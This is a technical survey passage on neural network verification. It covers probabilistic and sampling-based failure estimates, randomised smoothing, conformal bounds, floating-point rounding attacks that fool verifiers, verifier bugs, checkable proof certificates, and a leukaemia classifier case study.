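Where halving cuts a box doesn't depend on where the failures are. In the small network, repeated halving would cut x1 at 0, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, approaching the useful value of 0.5 only slowly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the cuts by running the network on sample points and keeping mostly those whose outputs are close to violating the property. They fit a regression tree to these points, which is a simple model that predicts a value by splitting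 the inputs at thresholds. They cut the box at those thresholds and use CROWN to check the resulting boxes. The samples only determine where to cut, so the bounds still hold with certainty.

This was up to 10 times faster than basic branch and bound on tests that included ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller. The method assumes Gaussian inputs, which have no upper or lower limit, so it starts from a box that contains, for example, 99.999% of the probability. Because the remaining 0.001% stays undecided, confirming a failure rate of one in a million would require a larger box.

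All these methods cut the inputs, so they struggle when there are many of them. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on ReLUs instead, as the best yes-or-no verifiers do. The small network then needs at most four cases:

- If both units are on, the property fails where x1 ≥ 0.5, an area of 0.11.
- If only the first is on, it fails where x1 + x2 ≥ 1, an area of 0.01.
- If only the second is on, it fails where x1 − x2 ≥ 1, also an area of 0.01.
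- If both are off, it never fails.

The total is exactly 0.13, without using ever smaller boxes. But the regions now have slanted edges, which makes their probabilities harder to compute. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of one probability per input. No such formula exists for a general polygon, and Boetius and colleagues gave this as the main obstacle to splitting on ReLUs.

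For Gaussian inputs, Wang and Tsiotras compute the probability that several related Gaussian quantities all fall below zero, which generally requires numerical approximation. For other distributions, they suggest numerical integration or random sampling, though sampling would mean the final bounds are no longer certain. Their method consistently beat earlier ones on problems with a medium to large number of inputs, including MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples at an earlier stage, to tighten the bounds inside the network, so its results hold only at a stated confidence level.

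### Approximating the preimage

The preimage of an output condition is the set of inputs whose outputs satisfy it. In the small network with e = 0.6, the preimage of m > 0 within the box is a six-sided polygon of area 1.31, which is the area of the box minus the failing area. Larger networks can have preimages made of an enormous number of pieces, so Kwiatkowska's group approximates the preimages.

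Linear bounds give such an approximation directly. In the small network, CROWN's lower bound on the margin m is −0.2 − x1. This bound falls as low as −0.8, so it cannot prove that the whole box is safe, but it is positive wherever x1 is below −0.2, which proves that a third of the box is safe. The margin is also at most 1 − 2·x1, so every safe input has x1 below 0.5. Before any splitting, the safe share is therefore known to be between 33.3% and 91.7%. The true share is 91.0%.

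Splitting tightens the approximation. After a cut at x1 = 0, new linear bounds prove that the left half and the part of the right half where x1 is below 0.15 are safe, for a total of 62.5%. The branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues would count only the left half at this stage, because it adds a box to a total only when the entire box is safe or failing.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) builds approximations of this kind that contain only inputs satisfying the property. Their volume is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the volume of all such inputs, even when the property fails for some inputs and robustness can't be proved. An approximation that may also include failing inputs gives only a maximum, which doesn't guarantee safety. *PREMAP* (2024) computes both kinds, representing each as a set of non-overlapping polytopes (polygons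 generalized to many dimensions) whose volumes can be added. It adjusts the linear bounds to bring the total volume as close as possible to that of the true preimage, whereas an ordinary verifier adjusts them to improve the worst case.

A preimage also shows where the failures are, which a single percentage does not. Marzari's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* (February 2026), extends the counting problem from measuring the unsafe regions to locating them. But for a network with many inputs, even a complete list of polytopes may not yield an exact failure probability, because computing the volume of a polytope is itself #P-hard.

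## Estimating failure rates by sampling

Exact failure probabilities take too long to compute for most networks with many inputs. A simpler approach is to draw random inputs, run the network on each one and count the failures. This works for a network of any size, but the draws may be unrepresentative, so the result is only valid at a stated confidence level.

### What a confidence level means

Suppose someone runs the small network with e = 0.6 on 18,445 random points in the box, and 1,650 of them violate the property. The observed failure rate is 8.9%, and they can state with 95% confidence that the true rate lies between 7.9% and 9.9%. The 95% describes the sampling procedure, not the probability that the network is safe. If many people repeated the experiment with fresh draws, at least 95% of them would get a range that contains the true rate, which is 9.0%.

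The number of draws comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for n independent draws:

P(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2·n·t²)

For an error below t = 0.01 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2·0.01²) = 18,444.4, so 18,445 draws are enough.

Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many draws, or about 1.84 million. The inequality also gives a wider margin of error than most rates need, because it has to hold even for rates near 50%, where observed rates vary most. With about 18,400 draws and a true rate of 9%, about 95% of observed rates would fall within 0.4 percentage points of the true rate.

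An error of one percentage point is too coarse for a network that should almost never fail. In that case it is better to ask how many draws in a row must pass. If the true failure rate is r, the probability that n draws all pass is (1 − r)^n. To show that r is below 0.1%, this probability must be at most 5% when r = 0.001:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so 2,995 draws without a failure are enough.

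As a rule of thumb, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in N after 3N draws without a failure, so a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws. The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance. Someone who finds a failure and keeps drawing fresh batches until one passes can no longer claim 95% confidence.

Neither formula depends on the size of the network or the number of its inputs, so a larger network takes longer to run on each draw but doesn't need more draws. Both results are finite-sample guarantees, meaning they hold for the actual number of draws, not just in the limit of infinitely many. They assume that the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about.

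The property may be false even if every sampled point passes. With e = 0.5001, it is false for the small network, but 2,995 random points would all pass about 74% of the time.

### QuanDA

In 2023, Naseer published QuanDA, a more elaborate sampling method, with Osman Hasan and Muhammad Shafique. It estimates how likely each unit in a network is to take values in different parts of its range.

QuanDA works through the network one layer at a time:

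1. Use interval propagation to find the lowest and highest value of every unit.
2. Divide each unit's range into five equal parts, called strata.
3. Pick random values from every combination of the previous layer's strata and calculate which stratum of the next unit they lead to.
4. Weight each result by the probability of the strata it came from, and add up the weights to get the probability of each stratum of the next unit.
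5. Repeat the whole calculation many times and average the results.

A layer of 50 units has 5^50 combinations of strata, or about 9 × 10^34. QuanDA therefore splits large layers into small groups of units, samples each group separately and combines the results. The calculations for units within a layer are independent, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel. On the first hidden layer, this was about 3,600 times as fast as a single-threaded program on an ordinary processor. Naseer could not compare the two on the other layers because the slower version took too long.

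The case study covered all 45 ACAS Xu networks and three safety properties. Even when all inputs were equally likely, the values in the first hidden layer were far from evenly spread, and some units almost always output zero. This supports Naseer's criticism of methods that assume evenly spread values.

The failure estimates are much less convincing. Naseer chose a maximum error of 0.05 at 87% confidence, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires 547 repetitions, or about 41 hours at the reported 4.5 minutes each. Naseer acknowledges in the dissertation that this error limit applies to individual layers and not to the network's final output. Running the network directly on 547 random inputs would take less than a second and give the same error limit and confidence for the final output.

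Some of the estimates, which Naseer presents as probabilities that a property holds, are also far from the known answers. For φ2 in network 4,3, the estimate is 0.32, but exact counting gives 0.986. Even if 0.32 were a failure probability, it would be far from the true value of 0.014. For φ4, which the dissertation numbers as its third property, the estimates range from 0.40 to 0.99, although Reluplex had reported proofs for 42 of the networks.

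This is probably because QuanDA passes on each unit's probabilities separately and so, like interval propagation, loses the information about which values occur together. More repetitions reduce random error but cannot correct this kind of error.

### Adaptive tests

Often the exact failure rate matters less than whether it is below some limit. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that saves samples by testing only whether the rate is below the limit. With a limit of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, the standard approach of estimating the rate first would take over 55 million samples. If the true rate is 30%, PROVERO needs only 4,246 to conclude that it is above the limit.

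The saving comes from trying easy comparisons first. The number of samples needed to tell a rate of at most a from a rate above b, with error probability d, is

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² / (b − a)² · ln(1/d).

At 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6 million samples to tell a failure rate of 10% from one of 10.1%, but only 875 to tell 15% from 25%. PROVERO starts with one wide interval below the limit on the failure rate and another above it. If the samples show that the rate is clearly low or clearly high, it stops. Otherwise it halves both intervals towards the limit and tests again. It needs the largest samples only when the true rate is very close to the limit.

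Each additional test increases the chance of a wrong answer. PROVERO therefore calculates the largest number of tests it might run and divides the permitted 1% chance of error among them, so the final answer has a finite-sample guarantee however many tests it took. If the true rate lies within the tolerance just above the limit, either answer is acceptable.

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image classifiers with up to about 50 million hidden units. It gave a yes-or-no answer for more than 95% of MNIST cases within 10 minutes each, and for more than 98% of cases on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, within 34 minutes each. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, was used for the much harder task of proving that there were no failures at all, and it timed out on all five ImageNet networks. In the strictest MNIST tests, the limit was 0.01% and the tolerance 0.1 percentage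 points, so a "yes" ruled out only failure rates above 0.11%.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Even an adaptive test may miss failures that are extremely rare. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting, which physicists developed to estimate the probability of rare events. It breaks one improbable event into a series of more probable steps.

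With e = 0.5001, for example, the small network fails on about one point in 10,000. Roughly 10% of the points in the box have a margin below 0.18. Of those, 10% have a margin below 0.02, 10% of those are below 0.002, and 10% of those are at or below 0. Multiplying the four shares gives 0.0001.

The algorithm starts with random draws and keeps the 10% with the lowest margins. It copies these until it has a full set again, then moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would raise the margin above the highest margin among the draws it kept. It repeats these steps until the margin reaches 0 or the estimated failure rate becomes too small to matter.

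Webb and colleagues tested this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already determined whether each of 500 properties of this network was true, and 172 were false. Splitting found a counterexample to every false property, usually in about 3 seconds. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10 billion draws per property, and still missed the 8 with the rarest failures. On a larger image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, and its results agreed with those from an hour of plain sampling.

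The method can also show effects that a yes-or-no answer would miss. Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist noise of up to 0.1. After about 20 passes through the data, failures under noise of 0.3 began to increase.

However, splitting has no finite-sample guarantee, as Baluta and colleagues point out. The estimate is correct on average only if the moved copies are spread properly over all the inputs below the current margin, and in practice they may stay close to where they started. If the failures lie in a small region surrounded by high margins, the copies may never reach it. Webb and colleagues treated estimates below e^−250, or about 10^−109, as zero in one experiment, but no feasible number of independent draws could confirm so small a rate. A positive estimate is more reliable in one respect, because it means the algorithm has found a real counterexample.

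### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses sampling to build a new classifier that provably resists attack. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of each input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies and returns the most common class.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing this answer. If the original network gives the most common class with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change of L2 size below

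R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, so a normally distributed value has probability p of being less than Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32.

To see why, consider the worst network that is consistent with p. Cohen and colleagues show that it has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the input by a distance d towards this boundary lowers the probability of the correct class to

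Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the normal function itself. In the example, a change of 0.16 lowers the probability from 90% to about 74%, and a change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, at which point another class could win. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works inside, so it applies to networks of any size.

In practice p is unknown and has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. This is another finite-sample guarantee, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is slightly below 1, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

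On ImageNet, their smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of the test images, and at radius 3 for 12%. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers the accuracy on unaltered images, which was 67% at the noise level used for the first result and 44% at the level used for the second. An L2 radius of 0.5 is also small when an attacker can change every pixel. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, each can shift by only about a third of one brightness level.

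The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. In the small network, with noise of σ = 0.25 around (0, 0), p is about 97.5% and the radius is 0.49. Suppose a flaw makes the network also misclassify every point within 0.01 of (0.1, 0). The original network then fails at a distance of only 0.09 from (0, 0), but less than 0.1% of the noisy samples fall in the flawed patch, so the smoothed classifier's radius is still 0.49. The smoothed classifier also classifies (0.1, 0) correctly, even though the original network does not.

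Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer. With 100 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per prediction and gave no answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, that fell to 1%. The original network also has to work well on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use uneven noise to certify regions other than a ball, but notes a series of negative results about smoothing.

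### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods use samples to predict a range that will contain most future outputs. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) describes a basic version by Hashemi and colleagues. They run the network on one set of random inputs to decide roughly where the outputs lie. They then run it on a separate calibration set, score each output by how unusual it is, and sort the scores. A score near the high end becomes the cut-off, and the predicted range is the box of outputs that score below it.

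If the calibration set has 999 inputs and the cut-off is the 990th-lowest score, a new random input has at least a 99% chance of producing an output inside the box. That figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so the box from an unlucky set could cover less. A stronger guarantee specifies both a violation rate and a confidence level. If the cut-off is the highest of 2,995 calibration scores, the box covers at least 99.9% of future outputs with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for 2,995 draws without a failure. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) shows a similar link between conformal prediction and scenario optimisation, an established sampling method.

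For a single property, counting failures is simpler and gives an equally strong guarantee. But engineers can check several properties against the same box without drawing new samples.

Conformal boxes cannot replace bounds on the worst case. With e = 0.4, the lowest margin among 2,995 random points in the small network would typically be about 0.2004. This is slightly above the true minimum of 0.2, so it is not a valid lower bound.

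Two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, NNV and its newer Python successor n2v, now include conformal methods. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of NNV, which offers these methods for problems that would take too long to answer with certainty. In the 2026 competition, NNV came fifth and n2v eighth. According to Ladner and colleagues, NNV's developers state that their conformal method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

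This creates a problem for the competition, because its results have no separate category for "probably holds". SobolBox, which came twelfth, reports that a property holds if sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They also lack a conformal guarantee, because the sampled points are not independent random draws. SobolBox picks points systematically and then searches near the most extreme outputs.

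### Attackers do not sample at random

The main objection to all estimates of failure rates is that an attacker chooses the worst input instead of a typical one, so a network with an extremely low failure rate can still be easy to attack.

The weighted sum from the first section shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs with weights of equal size, and noise can move each input up or down by e. The classifier fails if the noise lowers its score by at least half the largest possible amount. If every input moves up or down at random, the probability of failure is below 10^−42 by Hoeffding's inequality. A practical sampling test would almost certainly not find a failure, even though an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can cause one immediately.

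Baluta and colleagues offer a partial defence. For each image, they compared the largest noise size at which PROVERO certified a low failure rate with the smallest change that an attack needed. Across their networks, the average correlation was about 0.86 for one standard attack and 0.84 for another, so images that resist random noise tend to be harder to attack. But the correlation was only 0.39 for one network, and one cannot tell from a correlation how small a successful attack can be. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the failure rate when there is an effective attacker.

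Randomised smoothing avoids the objection because its proof covers every change within the radius. It uses random samples only to estimate how the original network behaves under noise that the classifier adds, which the attacker does not control.

Sensor noise and random hardware faults involve no attacker, so the failure rate is often the right measure. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robustness to attack from robustness to accidental corruption, such as blur, rain or a distorted signal. A network may fail worst-case verification because of a combination of pixel errors that would not occur by chance in the lifetime of the equipment.

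Even accidental failures may need to be very rare. A system that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a failure rate of 0.1% means 36 failures an hour. To show at 95% confidence that the system fails less than once per 1,000 hours on average, a tester would need about 108 million draws without a failure. At 3 milliseconds each, the average in PROVERO's ImageNet tests, this would take about 90 hours.

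The sampled images also have to resemble what the sensor will record. If the test noise affects each pixel independently but the real fault is a smear across the lens, the measured failure rate may be badly wrong. Even if the average rate is correct, failures may come in runs, because consecutive images share the same fog or dirty lens. A safety system that can tolerate one wrong image in a thousand may not cope with thirty in a row.

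## When a proof does not hold for the deployed network

A proof may not cover the network that people use, even if it proves the right property. Verifiers normally treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of nearly every calculation. The verifier also rounds its own calculations, and its code may have bugs.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits: about 16 in double precision and 7 in single precision. Each addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can matter. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give an example in double precision:

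(10^20 + 2020) − 10^20 = 0

(10^20 − 10^20) + 2020 = 2020

In the first line, 2020 is too small to change 10^20, so it disappears.

Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but a tiny rounding error can also break a proof. Suppose e is the largest single-precision number below 0.5, about 0.49999997. The small network's lowest margin is then 1 − 2e, or about 0.00000006, so the property holds. At the point (e, 0.25), a computer working in single precision gets the following:

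1. h1 = e + 0.25 rounds to 0.75.
2. h2 = e − 0.25 needs no rounding and is just below 0.25.
3. If the program calculates (1 − h1) − h2, the margin is about 0.00000003, which is still positive.
4. If it calculates 1 − (h1 + h2), the sum rounds to 1 and the margin is 0, which violates the property.

Both programs implement the same formula, but the property holds at this point for only one of them. Coarser number formats make the problem worse. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format used on AI chips, the same failure occurs at e = 0.498 if the chip rounds after every step, even though the true margin there is 0.004.

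Developers often can't say in what order their system will perform arithmetic operations. *TAO* (2025) notes that results vary with how the software groups additions, merges operations and schedules work on the hardware. Some systems remove this variation, but they run more slowly and take more engineering.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found such failures in ordinary trained networks. They trained small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and picked 32 test images from each dataset for which MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, had reported a proof of robustness. They then attacked each image in three steps:

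1. Darken the image until MIPVerify can only just prove robustness.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the point in the surrounding box where the margin is smallest.
3. Change pixels near that point at random, by up to 0.0000002 at a time, until the running network makes a mistake.

They repeated this for five ways of computing the network's convolutions, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, with 64 images tested for each method. It succeeded on half the images when the network used the Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, and on 8 to 18 images with each of the other methods.

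Inputs this close to the limit of what the verifier can prove would rarely occur by accident. Looser verifiers also have some protection, because they can't prove robustness in such borderline cases. CROWN, for example, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. But when Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they got CROWN to prove a false result too.

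Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for noise of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 does not solve the problem, because the error can still exceed that safety margin. Someone who designs the network can make the error as large as they like.

Zombori and colleagues built a network with a unit that adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is 10^17. The result is 1 if the computer adds the 1 last, but 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first, because rounding removes the 1. The unit therefore works as a switch that is on in the deployed network and off in the verifier's calculations. MIPVerify did not detect the switch in any setting they tried, with any of three solvers.

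They then built the switch into an MNIST classifier, so that slightly brightening the top left pixel changes every prediction to the next digit. The noise limit allows this change, so MIPVerify should have found a counterexample for every image. It found them for only 4.38% of images, the same as for the original network. Weights as large as 10^17 look suspicious, but Zombori and colleagues could replace them with smaller weights spread over 20 or 50 layers and still fool the verifier nearly every time.

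Zombori and colleagues' defence is to change each weight at random by up to one part in a billion. This did not affect accuracy, but the huge weights no longer cancelled, so the switch either stays off permanently or the verifier can detect it. In one test where the switch still worked, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the images. They expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

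Verifiers that allow for their own rounding errors avoid MIPVerify's mistake, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed in 2025 that these verifiers' proofs can still fail for the deployed network. The verifier correctly bounds the exact output, but the deployed network computes a rounded output that may lie outside those bounds. In the example with ω, a verifier that cancels ω and −ω first correctly gets 1, while a chip that adds in another order gets 0. The three built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in their environment and swap the classes only in some cases. Such a network can work correctly on an inspector's hardware and fail on the customer's. All the verifiers the researchers tested were vulnerable.

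These larger failures require a malicious designer, so they matter most when a certifier approves a network from an outside supplier. Developers who verify their own networks mainly need to worry about properties that hold by a very small margin.

### Bugs in verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. Zhou and colleagues traced some of the false proofs on their planted failures to how the software library auto_LiRPA handled average-pooling layers, which slide a small window across an image and average the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, and it computed invalid bounds without warning for networks where this was not true. On two such networks, alpha,beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all ten planted failures when splitting on ReLUs.

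Both tools used the same library, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, wrongly reported proofs for 29 of 30 planted failures in three other networks. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

Bugs like these are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. The competition now includes benchmarks designed to expose such errors, including a version of Zhou and colleagues' SoundnessBench. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance in the 2025 edition had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably meant the tool had a bug.

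Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, encodes 3-SAT puzzles as ReLU networks. Edoardo Manino created it from 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. Because Manino knows the right answer to each one, the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false claims of a violation.

### What the competition's error counts mean

Tools lose 150 points for a wrong answer, so the competition needs a rule for deciding which tool is wrong when they disagree. In 2026, the tool that reported a violation had to supply a valid counterexample. According to Ladner and colleagues, the input had to lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers ran the network on it using a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output violated the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample was correct and tools that had claimed a proof lost points. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation,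 the tool that supplied the counterexample still got full points, but the organisers did not penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

The tolerance avoids penalizing a tool for small rounding differences, but it also allows two contradictory answers to earn full points. For the small network with e = 0.49999, the lowest margin is 0.00002, so the property holds. A tool that proved the property and a tool that returned (0.49999, 0) as a counterexample would both score 10. Earlier competitions also applied a tolerance to the inputs, which could turn a true property into a false one.

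The organisers' table of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample, lists 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and alpha,beta-CROWN. Each count can include both false proofs and correctly reported violations that lack a valid counterexample. Agate's developer, for example, partly blames the tool's poor result on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The published table does not show how many of NeuralSAT's 94 are false proofs.

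A low error count is not strong evidence of soundness either, because the organisers usually discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox never proves anything, yet it got credit for reporting that 204 properties hold, and the table lists only two errors for it.

### Rounding outwards

The simplest remedy for rounding errors inside a verifier is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. For example, 10^17 + 1 lies between two neighboring double-precision numbers, 10^17 and 10^17 + 16, so the verifier keeps both as limits. Subtracting 10^17 gives a range from 0 to 16, which includes the correct answer, 1. PyRAT's developers say it handles floating-point errors soundly on ordinary processors.

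To cover the deployed network as well, the verifier must also allow for the network's own rounding errors. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error when a computer adds n numbers in any order:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ about (n − 1)·u·(|a1| + |a2| + … + |an|)

Here u is about 6 × 10^−8 in single precision and 1.1 × 10^−16 in double precision. For the sum of ω, −ω and 1 in double precision, the limit is about 44, so the verifier can prove only that the result lies between about −43 and 45, and can no longer prove that the switch is off. For a sum of 784 ordinary terms in single precision, the limit is only about 0.005% of the terms' total size.

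These calculations add little work, but the errors build up from layer to layer, so a verifier may be unable to prove properties that hold by a small margin. The formula also covers only plain sums, so the Winograd method, which rearranges multiplications too, needs a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore want verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to. They also considered verifying with exact arithmetic, but the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which no deep learning library they knew of offers.

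### Verifying the quantised network

In a quantised network, the weights and the values passed between layers are multiples of fixed steps, so a computer can run the network using whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total doesn't exceed the largest number the hardware can store.

Even on floating-point hardware, rounding can recover the exact result. Suppose the weights are multiples of s1 and the values are multiples of s0, so that every exact sum is a multiple of s0·s1. If the computer's error is at most E, and

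s0·s1 > 2E,

then rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. With both steps at 0.01, for example, any error below 0.00005 disappears.

The verifier has to analyse the quantised network, because quantising changes the function. With e = 0.46, the small network's lowest margin is 0.08. If a quantised version first rounds its inputs to the nearest 0.1, 0.46 becomes 0.5 and the margin at (0.46, 0) falls to 0, so the proof for the original network does not apply to the quantised one.

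Quantising removes the ambiguity about rounding but can make the proof harder. A ReLU has two straight pieces, whereas rounding produces a staircase with many steps, so each rounding operation may create many more cases to check. Even binarised networks, the extreme form of quantisation, can be hard to verify, as the traffic sign benchmark showed. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied training and verification much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

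### Proofs that a small program can check

Neither remedy helps if the verifier has a bug. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that leading verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code. Proving that much code correct is rarely practical. Instead, the verifier can output the steps of its proof as a certificate, which a much smaller program then checks.

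Suppose the verifier has split the small network with e = 0.4 into cases, and both ReLUs are on. The margin is then 1 − 2·x1, so a counterexample would have to satisfy:

x1 ≤ 0.4

−2·x1 ≤ −1

Doubling the first line and adding the second gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. In general, if the constraints are A·v ≤ b and the multipliers are λ, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives three conditions for the checker to test:

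λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0

Finding the multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which a computer can do exactly with fractions.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Omri Isac and colleagues used this idea in Marabou. The certificate is a tree that records every split and has a contradiction at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case, that any extra bounds the verifier derived are valid, and that each contradiction is correct. If a rounding error has made a contradiction invalid, the check fails at that branch and the user gets a warning. A slower but more precise solver can then redo the branch.

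The main drawback is the size of the proof. The Reluplex proofs of φ1 took 1.5 million splits, so a checker would have to confirm about that many contradictions. Removing unnecessary steps has cut the size of such proofs by 37% to 82% in tests. But no known method keeps them short for every network, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory.

The checker must also be trustworthy. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved that the certificates the new version accepts are correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2025). An earlier paper on this work, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*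 (2023), offers several checking modes because the most reliable checks do not scale as well.

Duong and colleagues designed a format that works with different verifiers. It records only the splits, so the proof for the small network with e = 0.4 has three lines:

z1 < 0

z1 ≥ 0 and z2 < 0

z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0

Producing the proof takes little extra work because the verifier already splits the problem into cases. The checker, about 800 lines of code, confirms that the cases are complete and uses Gurobi to show that none of them contains a counterexample. Duong and colleagues added the proof format to two verifiers and tested it on 400 problems from 16 networks, the largest with several thousand units and millions of parameters. The format covers fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

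The checker is short because it leaves most of the computation to Gurobi, so its results are only as reliable as Gurobi's. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers to guard against errors, but the network built by Zombori and colleagues made Gurobi and two other solvers fail in the same way. Checking multipliers with exact fractions avoids this weakness, but it proves a property only of the network computed in exact arithmetic, unless the constraints also describe the rounding in the deployed network.

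Most verification is still done without certificates. In *TorchLean*, a 2026 project to formalise neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, a full version of alpha,beta-CROWN is still in progress. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) notes that the newer solvers with probabilistic guarantees have no certified proofs either. The competition's organisers say a longer-term goal is to require a checkable proof for every property reported as true.

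## Using counterexamples to find bias and change the training data

One counterexample shows that a network has a fault, and a large collection may also show what kind of fault it is. In the small network with e = 0.6, every counterexample has an x1 of at least 0.4, while x2 can be anywhere in its range. Someone who saw these counterexamples but not the weights could guess that raising x1 causes the errors.

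### The leukaemia network

Naseer and colleagues used FANNet to analyse a classifier that distinguishes two types of leukaemia, ALL and AML, using readings for five genes selected from 7,129. They trained it on 38 samples. The trained classifier got all 38 right, as well as 32 of the 34 test samples (94.12%).

FANNet collected counterexamples at noise levels above the network's tolerance of ±11%. All the errors misclassified AML as ALL, and about 70% of the training samples (27 of 38) were ALL. No counterexample had positive noise on the fifth gene. The amount of noise needed to change a classification also varied greatly between patients. Noise of ±20% could change the classification of only 3 of the 32 patients, rising to 5 at ±30% and 8 at ±40%.

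The finding about the fifth gene turned out to be wrong. FANNet had not collected every counterexample, and when Naseer later used the faster FANNet+ to collect many more, a few had positive noise on that gene. A pattern in a list of counterexamples is only a hypothesis until a verifier checks it, in this case by searching only for counterexamples with positive noise on the fifth gene. Finding none would have proved the pattern.

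How often a pattern appears in the list of counterexamples is even less reliable, because a solver returns them in whatever order its search reaches them. FANNet found more counterexamples with positive noise on the second gene than with negative noise, but that doesn't show that positive noise causes errors more often. The probabilities that Naseer computed with Storm avoid this problem, and they confirmed the pattern for the fifth gene among AML patients.

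### What so few patients can show

The bias is real for these 32 patients, but it may not extend to others. At ±20% noise, only three patients change class, all of whom have AML. If the type of leukaemia made no difference, this would still happen by chance about 4% to 7% of the time. The eight who change class at ±40% are stronger evidence, although FANNet+ also found a few errors in the other direction at high noise.

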